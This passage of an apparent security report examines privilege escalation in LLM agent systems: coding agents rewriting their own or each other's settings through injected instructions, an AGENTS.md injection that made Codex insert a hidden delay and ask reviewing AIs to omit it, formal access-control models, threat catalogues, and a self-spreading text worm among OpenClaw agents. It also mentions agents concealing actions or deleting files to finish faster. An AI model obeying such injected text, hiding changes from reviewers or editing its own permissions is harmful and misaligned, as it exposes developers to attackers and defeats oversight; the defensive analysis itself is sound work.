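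Researchers disagree on what counts as privilege escalation in an agent. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define it as actions that exceed the least privilege the user's task requires. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, define it by who influenced the action. An action may proceed only if every principal that influenced it, meaning every person or program with its own permissions, would allow it. An agent that edits its settings on instructions from a web page escalates its privileges under both definitions. The definitions give different results if the example company's Deployer publishes a false price taken from a stranger's page. This is arguably not an escalation for Ji and colleagues, because the task requires publishing prices, but it is one for Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, because the stranger had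 no right to publish anything.

### Coding agents that changed their own settings

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published a series of posts on flaws in coding agents under the title "The Month of AI Bugs". An early post, *Amp Code*, describes how Sourcegraph's agent Amp could add entries to its own list of trusted commands. Amp could also add a tool server, which it then started immediately. It kept these settings in the user's private folder, outside the project. This is normally safer because most agents can write only inside the project, but Amp could write elsewhere without asking. Rehberger found the flaw in early July 2025, and Sourcegraph fixed it within days.

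The best-known case is GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes an attack in four steps.

1. The developer asks Copilot about a source file, web page or bug report in which an attacker has placed an instruction.
2. Copilot follows the instruction and adds one line to the project's settings file, creating the file if necessary. It saves the change to disk without showing it to the developer first.
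3. The new line turns off every request for confirmation, with immediate effect.
4. Copilot runs the attacker's program with the developer's rights.

The setting that turned off confirmations was experimental, but the ordinary release of the editor included it. Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it already knew of the problem and released a fix with its August updates. Two other researchers, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk, had also found the flaw, so it was not hard for researchers to find. Rehberger added that an attacker with this access could build a virus that spreads through shared projects.

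Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773*. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), the official entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, includes an assessment that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, made on 13 August 2025. CISA rated the technical impact as total, but it knew of no exploitation and did not consider the attack automatable.

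Rehberger tested Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), on 15 July 2025, the day AWS released it. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that Kiro could mark all commands as trusted by editing one settings file, and could add a tool server by editing another. AWS had fixed both problems by early August. Rehberger points out that an agent could make the same change without an attacker, either by mistake or to finish its task faster. He expects future agents to learn how to do this from their own documentation.

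AWS's security bulletin of 7 October, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), gives a milder account of the flaw, stating that the attack requires "local system access" to inject the instructions. Rehberger had placed his instructions in a source file on the computer, but he wrote that they could also arrive in an uploaded image or a tool's output. According to the bulletin, after the fix Kiro required a person to confirm these changes if the developer had set it to Supervised mode, but not if it was in Autopilot mode.

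Nicole Fishbein of the security firm Intezer and Eran Segal of Kodem Security showed in 2026 that Rehberger was right about remote text. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes their attack, in which a developer asks Kiro to fetch a web page and approves the download. The page contains instructions that a person can't see. Kiro follows them by adding a tool server to a settings file in the developer's home folder and reloading the settings, which starts the attacker's program. Sometimes a warning with an approval prompt appears, but Kiro reloads the settings whatever the developer answers.

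The attack succeeded within one or two attempts, but the developer in the demonstration had told Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. The attack would probably work less easily on an ordinary request. Fishbein also considers a request for a summary dangerous, but such a request doesn't tell Kiro to follow the page's instructions. Fishbein mentions that Kiro sometimes summarised the page and ignored the hidden text.

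It is hard to tell whether the August 2025 fix failed or never covered this case. Fishbein lists Autopilot, the default in workspaces the developer has marked as trusted, among the conditions tested, and the fix did not apply to Autopilot. Fishbein also found that Kiro protected other paths but not this file. AWS had repaired the tool-server flaw by April 2026. On 2 June, AWS reported in *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) that before version 0.11, Kiro's file-writing tool could change files that cause commands to run when someone opens a folder. Fishbein had tested versions 0.9.2 and 0.10.16 and confirmed the repair in a release of 0.11, so one change may have fixed both problems. However, Fishbein states that AWS assigned no CVE number to the tool-server flaw.

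A third bulletin, AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026), reports that before version 0.8.0, a developer could trigger an attacker's code just by opening a malicious project folder, without the agent writing anything. A vendor that protects its settings one file at a time has to find every file that can cause a program to run, and new features add more of them.

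Most of these fixes rely on a person who approves the change. Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, still considers such confirmations necessary, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model in his tests of Copilot, but he could still trick it reliably. But confirmations help only if people can see what they are approving. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose developers assumed that anyone who referred a bug report to it had consented to everything it might do. The IBM testers hid instructions in a bug report where the assistant would read them and the person would not. In Fishbein's attack, too, the developer approved only the download. A useful confirmation would have to show the developer what will change in the settings and block the change if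 the developer refuses.

### When one agent changes another's settings

After the first disclosures, several vendors stopped their agents from changing their own settings without permission, but the agents could still create and edit other files in the project. Many developers use two coding agents on the same code, for example so that one can review the other's work. Each agent could then edit the other's settings files. Rehberger had already warned of this in his post on Copilot, and later in 2025 he demonstrated it with Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*.

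An injected instruction makes Copilot add a tool server to Claude Code's settings. When the developer next starts Claude Code, it loads the changed settings and runs the attacker's program. Claude Code can then change Copilot's settings. Neither agent changes its own settings, so a rule against self-modification does not apply.

Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which did not consider it severe enough to fix immediately but said it might improve its mitigations. It was reasonable not to treat the problem as urgent, because the attack needs a successful injection, a developer who uses both products on one project, and a later session with the second agent. Microsoft also does not make Claude Code, and Copilot would be of little use if it could not write project files.

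The reply is harder to defend as a judgement of severity. Microsoft had rated the original Copilot flaw as high severity and fixed it, and the new attack also lets an attacker run a program of their choice as the developer. The extra conditions make that result less likely but no less harmful. The delay may also make the attack harder to trace, since the program starts in a session with a different product, perhaps days after Copilot read the hostile text. If Microsoft regards Claude Code's settings as Anthropic's concern, Anthropic can answer that it does not control what Copilot writes. Rehberger's proposal avoids this dispute by having an agent ask before it writes to any hidden file or folder, where most tools keep their settings, whichever product the file belongs to.

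Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on Linux and found that the route still worked half a year later. He learned of Rehberger's demonstration only after writing up his own. By March 2026 both products had become better at protecting themselves. Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default, but often asked for approval and was cautious about changes to certain files. Codex ran in a sandbox that let it write freely in the project but kept its own settings read-only. Both agents generally refused to weaken their own settings when asked, but each was willing to weaken the other's.

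Kaplan gives two reasons. First, the models treat their own settings as sensitive, but nobody has trained them to treat another product's settings as a security matter. Second, the sandbox is designed to prevent self-modification, so it protects one agent's settings and leaves the rest of the project writable, including the other agent's settings. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness: it had permission to write in a directory but had no way to distinguish the files there that mattered to someone else.

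The refusals were also less reliable than they looked, because they depended on the models' judgement of what each could see. Both agents usually recognised the plan when they were shown all of it, but an agent in a shared project seldom sees everything the other has read.

Kaplan compares the delay to an older trick with PowerShell, a command-line program for Windows. PowerShell runs a start-up script from the user's folder. An attacker with few rights can change the script and wait. If the user later starts PowerShell as an administrator, the script runs with administrator rights. With agents, the attacker may gain because the second agent asks for fewer approvals, has more tools or runs outside a sandbox, even if its account is no more powerful.

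Kaplan recommends settings that an administrator fixes for the whole computer and that project files cannot override. Both products offer such settings, but neither applied them by default, and an administrator has to set them up correctly for every agent in use. Kaplan reports no success rates. He also notes that Codex would still rewrite its own settings only two minor versions earlier, so his results for particular products may already be out of date. The underlying problem will probably last longer, because a coding agent must be able to write files to work, and in a shared project some of those files configure other agents.

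### An instruction file that a software package writes

Ordinary software can also write an agent's configuration. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of Codex in which the company's attack team wrote a malicious library and a small program that depended on it. A developer then asked Codex to change the program's greeting, and Codex began the task in a fresh, isolated environment without internet access.

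During the build, the library checked whether it was running inside Codex. If so, it wrote an AGENTS.md file, which Codex loaded. The file contained a claim of authority over the developer's request, along with instructions to insert a five-minute pause at the start of the program and leave the pause out of Codex's reports. Codex inserted the pause and added a code comment asking any AI summarising the change not to mention it. The library's instruction thus passed through Codex towards a second agent, which describes changes for human reviewers.

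NVIDIA acknowledges that the attacker in its scenario could already run code in the environment, since any dependency can. According to the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not add significantly to the risk of a compromised dependency.

OpenAI is largely right about the case NVIDIA built. The program calls the library whenever it runs, so the library could have paused for five minutes by itself. But once Codex has written the pause into the developer's own code, removing the library no longer removes it. The pause also arrives as a proposed change from an agent the developer trusts, with a description meant to hide it. A reviewer who reads every line would notice a five-minute pause but might miss a subtler flaw.

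OpenAI's argument depends on the agent having few powers that the library lacks. Codex ran in the same isolated environment as the library, and its only additional power was to propose a change. If the library instead wrote the instruction file of an agent that holds the password to a company's web server, the library could publish on the server through that agent without access to the password. The risk added by such a file therefore depends on what the agent reading it can do that its writer can't, which operators can work out for their own systems.

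### Calculating an agent's reach

The following measure is an illustration devised here, not a published result. Let P(a) be the permissions that agent a has now, and W(a) the set of agents whose configuration a can write. For each agent b, let G(b) be the permissions that b's configuration could grant it. The reach of a is then

R(a) = P(a) ∪ ⋃ [ G(b) ∪ R(b) ], where the large union covers every b in W(a).

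An agent's reach, R(a), consists of its own permissions plus, for each agent it can configure, that agent's reach and whatever the configuration could unlock. If agents can configure each other in a circle, R(a) is the smallest set that satisfies the formula for every agent. Starting with each agent's own permissions and applying the formula repeatedly until nothing changes gives this set.

Suppose that the Researcher in the example company saves its notes in a shared folder that also contains the Deployer's settings file. The values are as follows.

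P(Researcher) = {read web pages, write in the shared folder}
P(Deployer) = {publish on the web server}
G(Deployer) = {run any program}
W(Researcher) = {Deployer}, and W(Deployer) is empty.

The Deployer can configure nobody, so R(Deployer) = P(Deployer). For the Researcher the formula gives

R(Researcher) = {read web pages, write in the shared folder, run any program, publish on the web server}.

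The agent that reads strangers' web pages can therefore reach the web server without the Planner, even though it has no password. It can also gain a power that no agent in the company has yet, because the Deployer's settings could unlock that power. An auditor who listed only the agents' present permissions would miss this.

A program that runs as the user can usually write the settings of the Planner and the Mailer too. If it can, both join W(Deployer), and the formula has to be applied again. The table gives the Researcher's reach under different arrangements.

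| Arrangement | What the Researcher can reach beyond its own permissions |
|---|---|
| It cannot write the Deployer's configuration | Nothing |
| It can write the Deployer's instructions, but an administrator has fixed the Deployer's permissions | The web server |
| It can also write the Deployer's permissions | The web server, and any program on the machine |
| The same, and programs on the machine can write the other agents' settings | All of these, the company's email, and the Planner's power to create agents |

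Kaplan recommends that administrators fix the settings. This empties G(Deployer) but not R(Deployer), because the Researcher can still tell the Deployer what to publish. Moving the Deployer's whole configuration to a location where the Researcher has no write access empties both.

If two agents can write each other's settings, as Copilot and Claude Code could, then under the formula each has the powers of both, plus any that either agent's settings can unlock. An operator gains little by running a strict agent beside a lax one on the same files, because an attacker can start with whichever is easier to mislead.

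Reach measures what could happen but not how often it would. For an attack to work, the attacker must get an instruction past the first model, and the second agent must load the changed file. The formula also covers only writes to configuration. The Researcher's reports can influence the Planner without changing a file, so an agent's real influence may be larger than its reach.

### Whether a right can leak

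The formula assumes a fixed set of agents, but an agent factory keeps creating new ones and giving them rights. Researchers studied the general problem for operating systems in the 1970s. They asked whether somebody who has no access to a file now could ever obtain it, which resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe a system as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a list of basic operations, which enter or delete rights, or create or destroy subjects or objects. A right r leaks if some sequence of commands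 enters r into a cell that did not contain it. The starting state is safe for r if no sequence of commands can leak r.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. They constructed a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's tape and owns the subject that represents the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Each command carries out one move, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. The right representing the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide safety for every such protection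 system.

The result holds only for systems that can create subjects without limit and whose commands can perform several operations at once. If the system cannot create anything, safety is decidable, but the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the system. Safety is also decidable if every command performs a single operation. Harrison and colleagues call such systems "not terribly realistic", because no single command can both create a file and make its creator the owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in Harrison and colleagues' paper, one of them in a proof about the complexity of the single-operation case.

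An agent factory can meet both conditions for undecidability, because an orchestrator may create children repeatedly and normally creates and configures each one in a single step. Capping the number of agents makes safety decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues warn that such limits do not make it easy to decide. They also stress that their theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. A company with four agents and a short list of rules can work through the cases, but no program can check every factory that a vendor's customers might build.

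Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, obtained a much better result by fixing the rules in advance. Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph, in which an arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Rights can change in only four ways:

- **Take:** if x has the right t over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the right g over y, x can give y any right that x has.
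- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, restates the theorem for graphs that contain only subjects. Subject p can acquire a set of rights α over q if and only if

1. subjects that have rights over q hold all of α between them, and
2. a path of arrows labelled t or g connects p to each of those subjects.

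The direction of the arrows does not matter, because two subjects that cooperate can pass a right either way. A computer can check the conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph. Passive objects such as files make the conditions stricter, but the check still takes linear time. Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that this holds even if the system can create objects without limit, so the speed comes from the fixed rules and not from a ban on creation.

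In this model, the Researcher's attack on the Deployer starts with permission to write the Deployer's configuration, which gives the Researcher t over the Deployer. The Deployer has t over the user's account, because the Deployer's settings can unlock what the account may do, and the account has the right to run programs. The Researcher takes t over the account from the Deployer, then uses it to take the right to run programs.

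Even without the shared folder, the graph has a path from the Researcher to the Deployer. The Planner configures both, so arrows labelled t and g connect it to each of them, and the theorem implies that the Researcher can acquire the Deployer's rights. The same holds in any factory in which one parent can configure all the children and hand out their rights. Rights can always leak in such a factory, so the test should be which agents would have to act. Snyder shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must take part in a given leak. With the shared folder, the Researcher can take the Deployer's rights by itself, but without it the Planner must also act, which gives the operator one more place to stop the attack.

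Harrison and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty by removing "reliable" subjects from the table before the test. These were subjects that could pass on a right but that the owner trusted not to. Removing the Planner would make the company's system look safe, but an operator may treat the Planner as reliable only if a mechanism outside the model limits what it can hand out. Triedman and colleagues' experiments with false error reports showed that an orchestrator can pass on a power because of what a child agent has read.

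The take-grant model is also much simpler than real systems. In the model, a subject with t over another can take any of its rights, whereas a real agent's permissions may depend on the time, the file or a person's approval. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, concludes that the model can find security flaws in existing systems if suitably extended. Bishop adds rules for information, which can move without any transfer of rights, as when someone shows a document to a person who isn't allowed to open it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that agents can also reason about their permissions and combine them. Many classical schemes only prevent each agent from passing on more rights than it has, which does not stop an agent from using two permitted actions together to do something that nobody would have permitted.

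## Late 2025 to 2026: published threat catalogues

The take-grant model shows which rights can leak, but an operator also needs to know which attacks to expect. Security teams usually start with a threat catalogue, a published list of attacks, sorted and described. Four works on agents serve this purpose, each made with a different method. OWASP asked experts, MITRE collected reported attacks, a writer for the Cloud Security Alliance went through one product's code, and a small group called Crew Scaler had an AI model list what might go wrong. The method largely determines which threats each work leaves out.

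### OWASP: ten risks chosen by experts

OWASP published its first guide to threats against agents in February 2025. According to *MATRA* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's attack surface, the guide covers agent design, memory, planning and autonomy, tool use, and deployment and operations. In December 2025 OWASP added a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the list. The December edition was still current in August 2026.

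*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the list's leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), summarises the ten entries and gives examples for some.

| Entry | Risk | Example named |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden text changes what an agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | An agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | An agent acts beyond its intended scope with credentials it should not have | None |
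| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads an agent to run code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted memories change an agent's later behaviour | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect groups of agents | None |
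| ASI08 Cascading failures | False signals spread through automated pipelines | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | Polished explanations persuade people to approve harmful actions | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent conceals what it does or acts on its own account | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that "these are not theoretical risks", but their post gives no example for four of the entries. Three of those four (ASI03, ASI07 and ASI08) concern what passes between agents, the area where evidence matters most for systems in which agents create other agents. The post is only an announcement, so the lack of an example doesn't mean that no incident has occurred.

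ASI03 comes closest to describing an agent factory. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access. *OWASP ASI03*, a page by the security vendor PointGuard AI, divides the entry into several patterns, including the confused deputy. In another pattern, a manager with high privileges gives all of its access to a worker with a narrow job, as if the Planner gave the Mailer the web server's password along with the mail account.

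OWASP circulated a public draft of its list, received thousands of comments and appointed a review board that included staff of Microsoft, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute, and Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency, NIST. This process removes far-fetched threats, but it favours risks that many reviewers already recognise, and the list is limited to ten entries. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which promotes Cisco's own framework, objects that the list contains little about the stages of a system's life, gives little detail on how attacks appear, and is hard to turn into controls. The objection about stages applies to agent factories, since none of the ten entries is about the moment when one agent creates another.

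### MITRE: attacks that somebody has reported

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, is a much larger catalogue arranged by what an attacker does. A tactic is the attacker's immediate aim, such as getting into a system or staying there, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July 2026 version has 16 tactics.

Each technique has one of three grades for the strength of the evidence, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). "Feasible" means the technique worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" means it worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker used it in a real incident. OWASP's list has nothing comparable, so readers cannot tell from an entry's position how often the attack happens.

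In autumn 2025 MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, to add agent-specific techniques to its catalogue. Zenity's chief technology officer also sat on OWASP's review board, so the two catalogues are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

One of these techniques, Modify AI Agent Configuration, covers the attacks on Copilot and Kiro. MITRE grades it as demonstrated and describes its effect on other agents that share the changed file. In January 2026, MITRE added Deploy AI Agent, which it grades as realized. In this technique, an attacker starts an agent inside the victim's systems, writes its instructions, and may give it excessive permissions and turn off requests for confirmation. This resembles one agent creating another, except that the attacker is the creator.

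The grades can also show where evidence is still weak. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, in which someone plants text in a data source that an agent reads through a tool, is graded only "feasible". Naik and colleagues' database attack works this way, and they too tested it only in an experiment.

MITRE (2026) gave an example of how the catalogue grows when it examined four attacks on OpenClaw from late January and early February:

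- A researcher found hundreds of control panels open to the internet and could read credentials for other services from OpenClaw's configuration file.
- Researchers published a poisoned skill as a demonstration.
- A researcher built a link that changed OpenClaw's configuration, and so turned one click into control of the whole computer.
- Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer built a web page that planted lasting instructions in the agent's later system prompts.

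Changing an agent's configuration was among the most common techniques in these cases, and MITRE listed its mitigation as still under investigation. MITRE presented the techniques in its summary as unique to OpenClaw, which is doubtful for this one. MITRE had added it to ATLAS on 30 September 2025, and by the date given in *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), Peter Steinberger released the first version of OpenClaw almost two months later.

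All four cases came from security researchers. A catalogue built from reports has firm evidence for its entries, but it lags behind attackers who keep their methods secret, and it covers popular products better because more researchers study them. The same bias may affect the exercises that MITRE is developing from ATLAS. MITRE (2026) reported in May that the initial scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, which are much simpler targets than a factory. ATLAS also describes only what adversaries do. If the Deployer deletes files to finish its task faster, there is no attacker technique for MITRE to record. OWASP covers such cases under ASI10.

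### MAESTRO: one product's code, layer by layer

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes analyses that use a method called MAESTRO. The analyst looks for threats in each of seven layers of a system: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) applied the method to OpenClaw's code in February 2026. It gives each threat a number, a severity and a mitigation, and usually names the source file concerned.

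In OpenClaw's code, Huang found a tool that lets an agent start sub-agents, possibly with different permissions. The broader catalogues cover this feature only in general terms. Huang rates its abuse as a high-severity threat because an attacker could start unauthorised sessions, use them to bypass controls, or give them elevated access. He says that sub-agents receive a restricted set of tools by default and that an operator must explicitly allow session creation.

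He rates two related threats as medium severity. Messages between agents bypass the normal authorisation controls, and sub-agents lack formal proof of identity, so it is hard to trace on whose behalf a sub-agent acted. The second threat would matter to the example company after an attack, because the web server's log might record that the Deployer published a false price, but not which agent had created that Deployer or for what task.

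A review of this kind depends on what the reviewer asks about the code. Huang's entry for AGENTS.md and similar files covers the risk of their contents leaking to users, which would help an attacker plan. The entry omits the possibility that an attacker might rewrite the files, although MITRE found configuration changes in several OpenClaw attacks that same month. His mitigations also mix existing protections with ones that should be added, and reading the code cannot show whether a mitigation withstands an attack. Such a review also goes out of date quickly. Li and colleagues report that a public tracker gained nine new OpenClaw security entries in four days in March 2026, a month after Huang's analysis.

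### Crew Scaler: a list generated with AI

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a four-phase attempt to produce a list of threats thorough enough to measure other frameworks against.

1. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters.
2. They prompted an AI model to find threats to each component, and to explain why each threat differed from the known risks of a single model. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which one professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed.
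3. They planned a separate literature search for every candidate.
4. They began the searches, which were still under way when they published.

The resulting taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories. Three of the categories, injection, memory poisoning and data leakage, are already known from single agents. The other six are workflow architecture, identity and provenance, trust exploitation, non-determinism, timing and monitoring, and agent-tool coupling, which covers what an attacker can do through an agent's tools without breaking them.

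Enumeration can find a threat before anyone has reported an attack. One item concerns approval screens that show a person what one agent intends but hide what other agents will do as a result, such as calling a payment service or changing a financial database. The owner of the example company might approve "send out the weekly comparison" without knowing that the Deployer is about to overwrite a page. But the method does little to show how likely each threat is, and it produces duplicates. Two separately numbered items both describe coding suggestions that run tools without showing the user what runs.

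### How much the catalogues cover

Nguyen and colleagues then scored 16 frameworks against every threat on a scale from 1 to 3, and treated an average of 2 as the minimum expected. Non-determinism, an agent's tendency to act differently on the same input, had the lowest average across the frameworks at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. OWASP's agentic security initiative, the programme behind the Top 10, had the best overall coverage at 65.3 per cent. The US Defense Department's CDAO Generative AI Responsible AI Toolkit had the best coverage of development and operation. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

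The percentages need care. Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is impossible if 65.3 per cent is the share of threats that OWASP covers. They may have divided the average score by the maximum of 3. In that case OWASP's average is 0.653 × 3 = 1.96, just below their own minimum, and a framework that scored the lowest mark on everything would still get 33.3 per cent. Measured from that floor, coverage is

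(average − 1) / (3 − 1),

which gives about 48 per cent for OWASP, so even the best framework overall falls short of half.

The method is also biased against NIST's publications. In the second phase, the AI model was instructed to leave out risks that those publications already addressed, so they could hardly score well against the resulting list. ATLAS is at a smaller disadvantage because it records reported attacks and so cannot score well on threats that nobody has carried out. The study supports the modest conclusion that general frameworks lack specific guidance for many multi-agent threats, but it is poor evidence for choosing between those frameworks.

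NIST has begun to collect views on the subject. Nguyen and colleagues submitted their paper in response to a NIST request for information, which an agency uses to gather comments before it decides what guidance to write. They describe NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as covering AI systems broadly, so operators would have to work out for themselves how these documents apply to a parent agent and the agents it creates.

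### The catalogues applied to the example company

The table compares how the four works cover five parts of an agent factory. "Named" means that an entry describes the part itself, "general" that a broader entry would include it, and "absent" that there is no entry of either kind. The ratings are judgements and do not come from the catalogues themselves. The ratings for Nguyen and colleagues are based on the nine categories, so a part rated "general" in that column may have a more specific item among the 193.

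| Part of the factory | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS | MAESTRO on OpenClaw | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Planner creates the Deployer | General (ASI03) | General (Deploy AI Agent) | Named (abuse of session creation) | General (workflow architecture) |
| The Deployer inherits the Planner's memory | General (ASI06) | General (memory poisoning) | General (poisoning of the memory store) | General (memory poisoning) |
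| The Planner grants tools and credentials | Named (ASI03) | General (Deploy AI Agent, credentials in configuration) | Named for tools, general for credentials | General (agent-tool coupling, identity and provenance) |
| The Researcher can edit the Deployer's configuration | General (ASI05) | Named (Modify AI Agent Configuration) | General (access to the state folder) | General (agent-tool coupling) |
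| One agent can stop another | General (ASI02) | General (the tactic Impact) | General (tool misuse) | General (agent-tool coupling) |

ATLAS gets only "general" for creation because its Deploy AI Agent entry would cover a hijacked Planner that starts an agent for an attacker, but not a Planner that gives the Deployer too many rights by mistake. The memory entries are similarly limited to cases where an attacker plants something that an agent reads later. They would cover a planted note passed from the Planner to the Deployer, but not an outdated price list that the Deployer inherited, since nobody planted it.

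On editable configuration, Huang notes that OpenClaw's security audit checks whether other users of the computer can write to its state folder. That check would not protect the Deployer from the Researcher if both ran under the same user account, as agents on one machine often do.

No cell is marked "absent", but this is mainly because every catalogue has an entry on tool misuse that is broad enough to include almost anything. Stopping another agent is a legitimate power that an attacker can use destructively, so ASI02 technically covers it. An operator who read ASI02 would probably think of deleted files and would be unlikely to ask whether the Researcher can shut down the agent that checks its work.

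### Whether agent creation needs its own threat model

The best argument for relying on a general catalogue is that people already use one. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that AWS and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier guide or build it into products, and that NVIDIA's safety framework draws heavily on OWASP's advice on threat modelling. If a customer, a supplier and an auditor all write "ASI03", they know roughly what they are discussing, and they would lose some of that shared understanding if they adopted another vocabulary. Many threats that arise when one agent creates another are also already familiar. For example, a password that gives too much access is dangerous whether a person or the Planner handed it over. If Paul and Nandy's ranking is right, outside text remains the easiest way for an attacker to get in, so an operator with little time should probably start there.

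A catalogue of separate attacks is poorly suited to finding faults in a handover, where permitted actions can combine to cause harm. Harrison and colleagues' theorem is another reason to examine the rules for creating agents especially carefully. Creation is also a convenient time for a check, because the framework has the child agent's whole configuration before the child does anything.

The choice should depend on whether agent creation calls for a different remedy. For credentials it mostly doesn't, and ASI03 is enough to prompt the right question. Memory does need a different remedy, because defenses against poisoning usually focus on keeping hostile entries out of a store, while a parent agent must also decide which harmless entries its child should receive. The right to stop other agents also needs separate treatment, because it is a relation between two agents and an operator who reviews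 them one at a time can miss it. These gaps are narrow enough for a short supplement, such as the invariants for agent creation that researchers proposed in spring 2026. An operator could attach those invariants to ASI03 and ASI06 and keep the shared numbering for everything else.

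## Early 2026: worms in agents' configuration files

In spring 2026, researchers at Peking University and four other institutions built a worm that spreads from one OpenClaw agent to another by itself, unlike the OpenClaw attacks that MITRE described. They tested it on an isolated network and describe it in a paper called *AgentWorm*, which is also the worm's name. The worm is plain text, and it can spread because of how OpenClaw assembles an agent's instructions each time the agent starts.

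### What OpenClaw loads at each start

*Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan et al., 2026) describes OpenClaw as a service that runs continuously rather than starting afresh for each request. A process called the gateway connects the agent to a language model, messaging services and the computers it works on. The project's own telemetry recorded more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. An agent can take part in group chats, on Reddit, or on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and in each of these places it reads what people and other agents post.

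Each OpenClaw agent has a workspace folder of text files. SOUL.md describes its personality and values. AGENTS.md contains its working rules, including steps to carry out at the start of every session. Other files hold its memories, and installed skills add more instructions. When a session begins, OpenClaw copies all this text into the system prompt without checking who wrote it or whether anyone has changed it. By convention, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md have the highest priority and memory the lowest, but OpenClaw doesn't enforce this ranking, and a skill's set-up instructions can include a step that has the agent edit AGENTS.md.

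A stranger's message in a group chat normally affects the agent only while it remains in the current conversation. If the agent copies the message into AGENTS.md, every later session starts with it in the system prompt. The message gains authority, as it would if the example company's Planner copied it into the Deployer's instructions, but here the agent is configuring its own future sessions. In the default set-up, only the model's judgement prevents the agent from copying the message into the file.

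### How the worm copies itself

Suppose the Researcher runs on OpenClaw and belongs to a group chat where suppliers' agents post their prices. One of those agents is infected with the worm.

1. The infected agent persuades the Researcher to add two entries to its AGENTS.md. One is a step to carry out at start-up, and it contains the attacker's task. The other is a general rule about how to behave in shared channels.
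2. At the next start, OpenClaw loads the file and the Researcher carries out the task.
3. When the Researcher next posts in a shared channel, the general rule makes it include the infection in its message. Any agent that reads the message is the next target.

An infected agent can spread the infection in three ways: by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a malicious skill, or writing the text directly into its message. A page or a skill gives every victim an identical copy. With direct messages, each model has to write the text out again, and the wording becomes less authoritative each time, so after a few agents a coordinator's order reads like a colleague's suggestion.

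The researchers paired each route with three tasks for the victim: collecting information about the computer, using up its resources, and fetching new orders from the attacker's server. The third is the most dangerous in the long run because the attacker can change the orders without reinfecting the agent.

### What the trials found

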